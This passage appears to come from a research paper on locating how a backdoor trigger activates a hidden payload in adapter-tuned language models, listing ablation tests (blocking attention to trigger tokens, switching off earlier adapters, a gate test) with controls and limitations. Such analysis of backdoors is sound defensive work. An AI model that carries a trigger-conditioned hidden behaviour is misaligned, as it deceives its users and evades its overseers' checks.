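| Attention after the adapter | Keep the adapter's output, but stop later layers from attending to the trigger's tokens | The payload disappears |
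| Earlier adapter | Switch off the earlier adapters and record a·x again | a·x no longer separates triggered prompts from clean ones |

The gate test should change only the adapter's part of the MLP's output, because changing the rest would also disturb what the base model computes about the prompt. The test doesn't apply to adapters on the down_proj matrix, such as those of Wang and colleagues, because they come after the gate.

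Blocking attention to the trigger is more specific than restoring the original queries, since the model can still attend to the two options. As a control, one could block attention to an ordinary phrase of the same length. The test can miss cases where earlier layers have already copied the trigger's information to other tokens. It also doesn't show whether the adapter redirected attention or relied on the base model's existing attention to the trigger. To help distinguish those two cases, one could freeze the later attention weights at their values with the adapter switched off, as Cheng and colleagues did for refusal.

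More than one test may remove the payload, because the condition can depend on several components in sequence. Attention may first carry the trigger to the token where the adapter reads it, the read vector a may respond moderately, and the gate may then suppress the remaining adapter output on clean prompts. In that case, effect sizes matter more than whether the payload disappears. If a·x is twice as large on triggered prompts and the gate lets through ten times as much of b, most of the selection happens in the base model, even though the read vector responds to the trigger.
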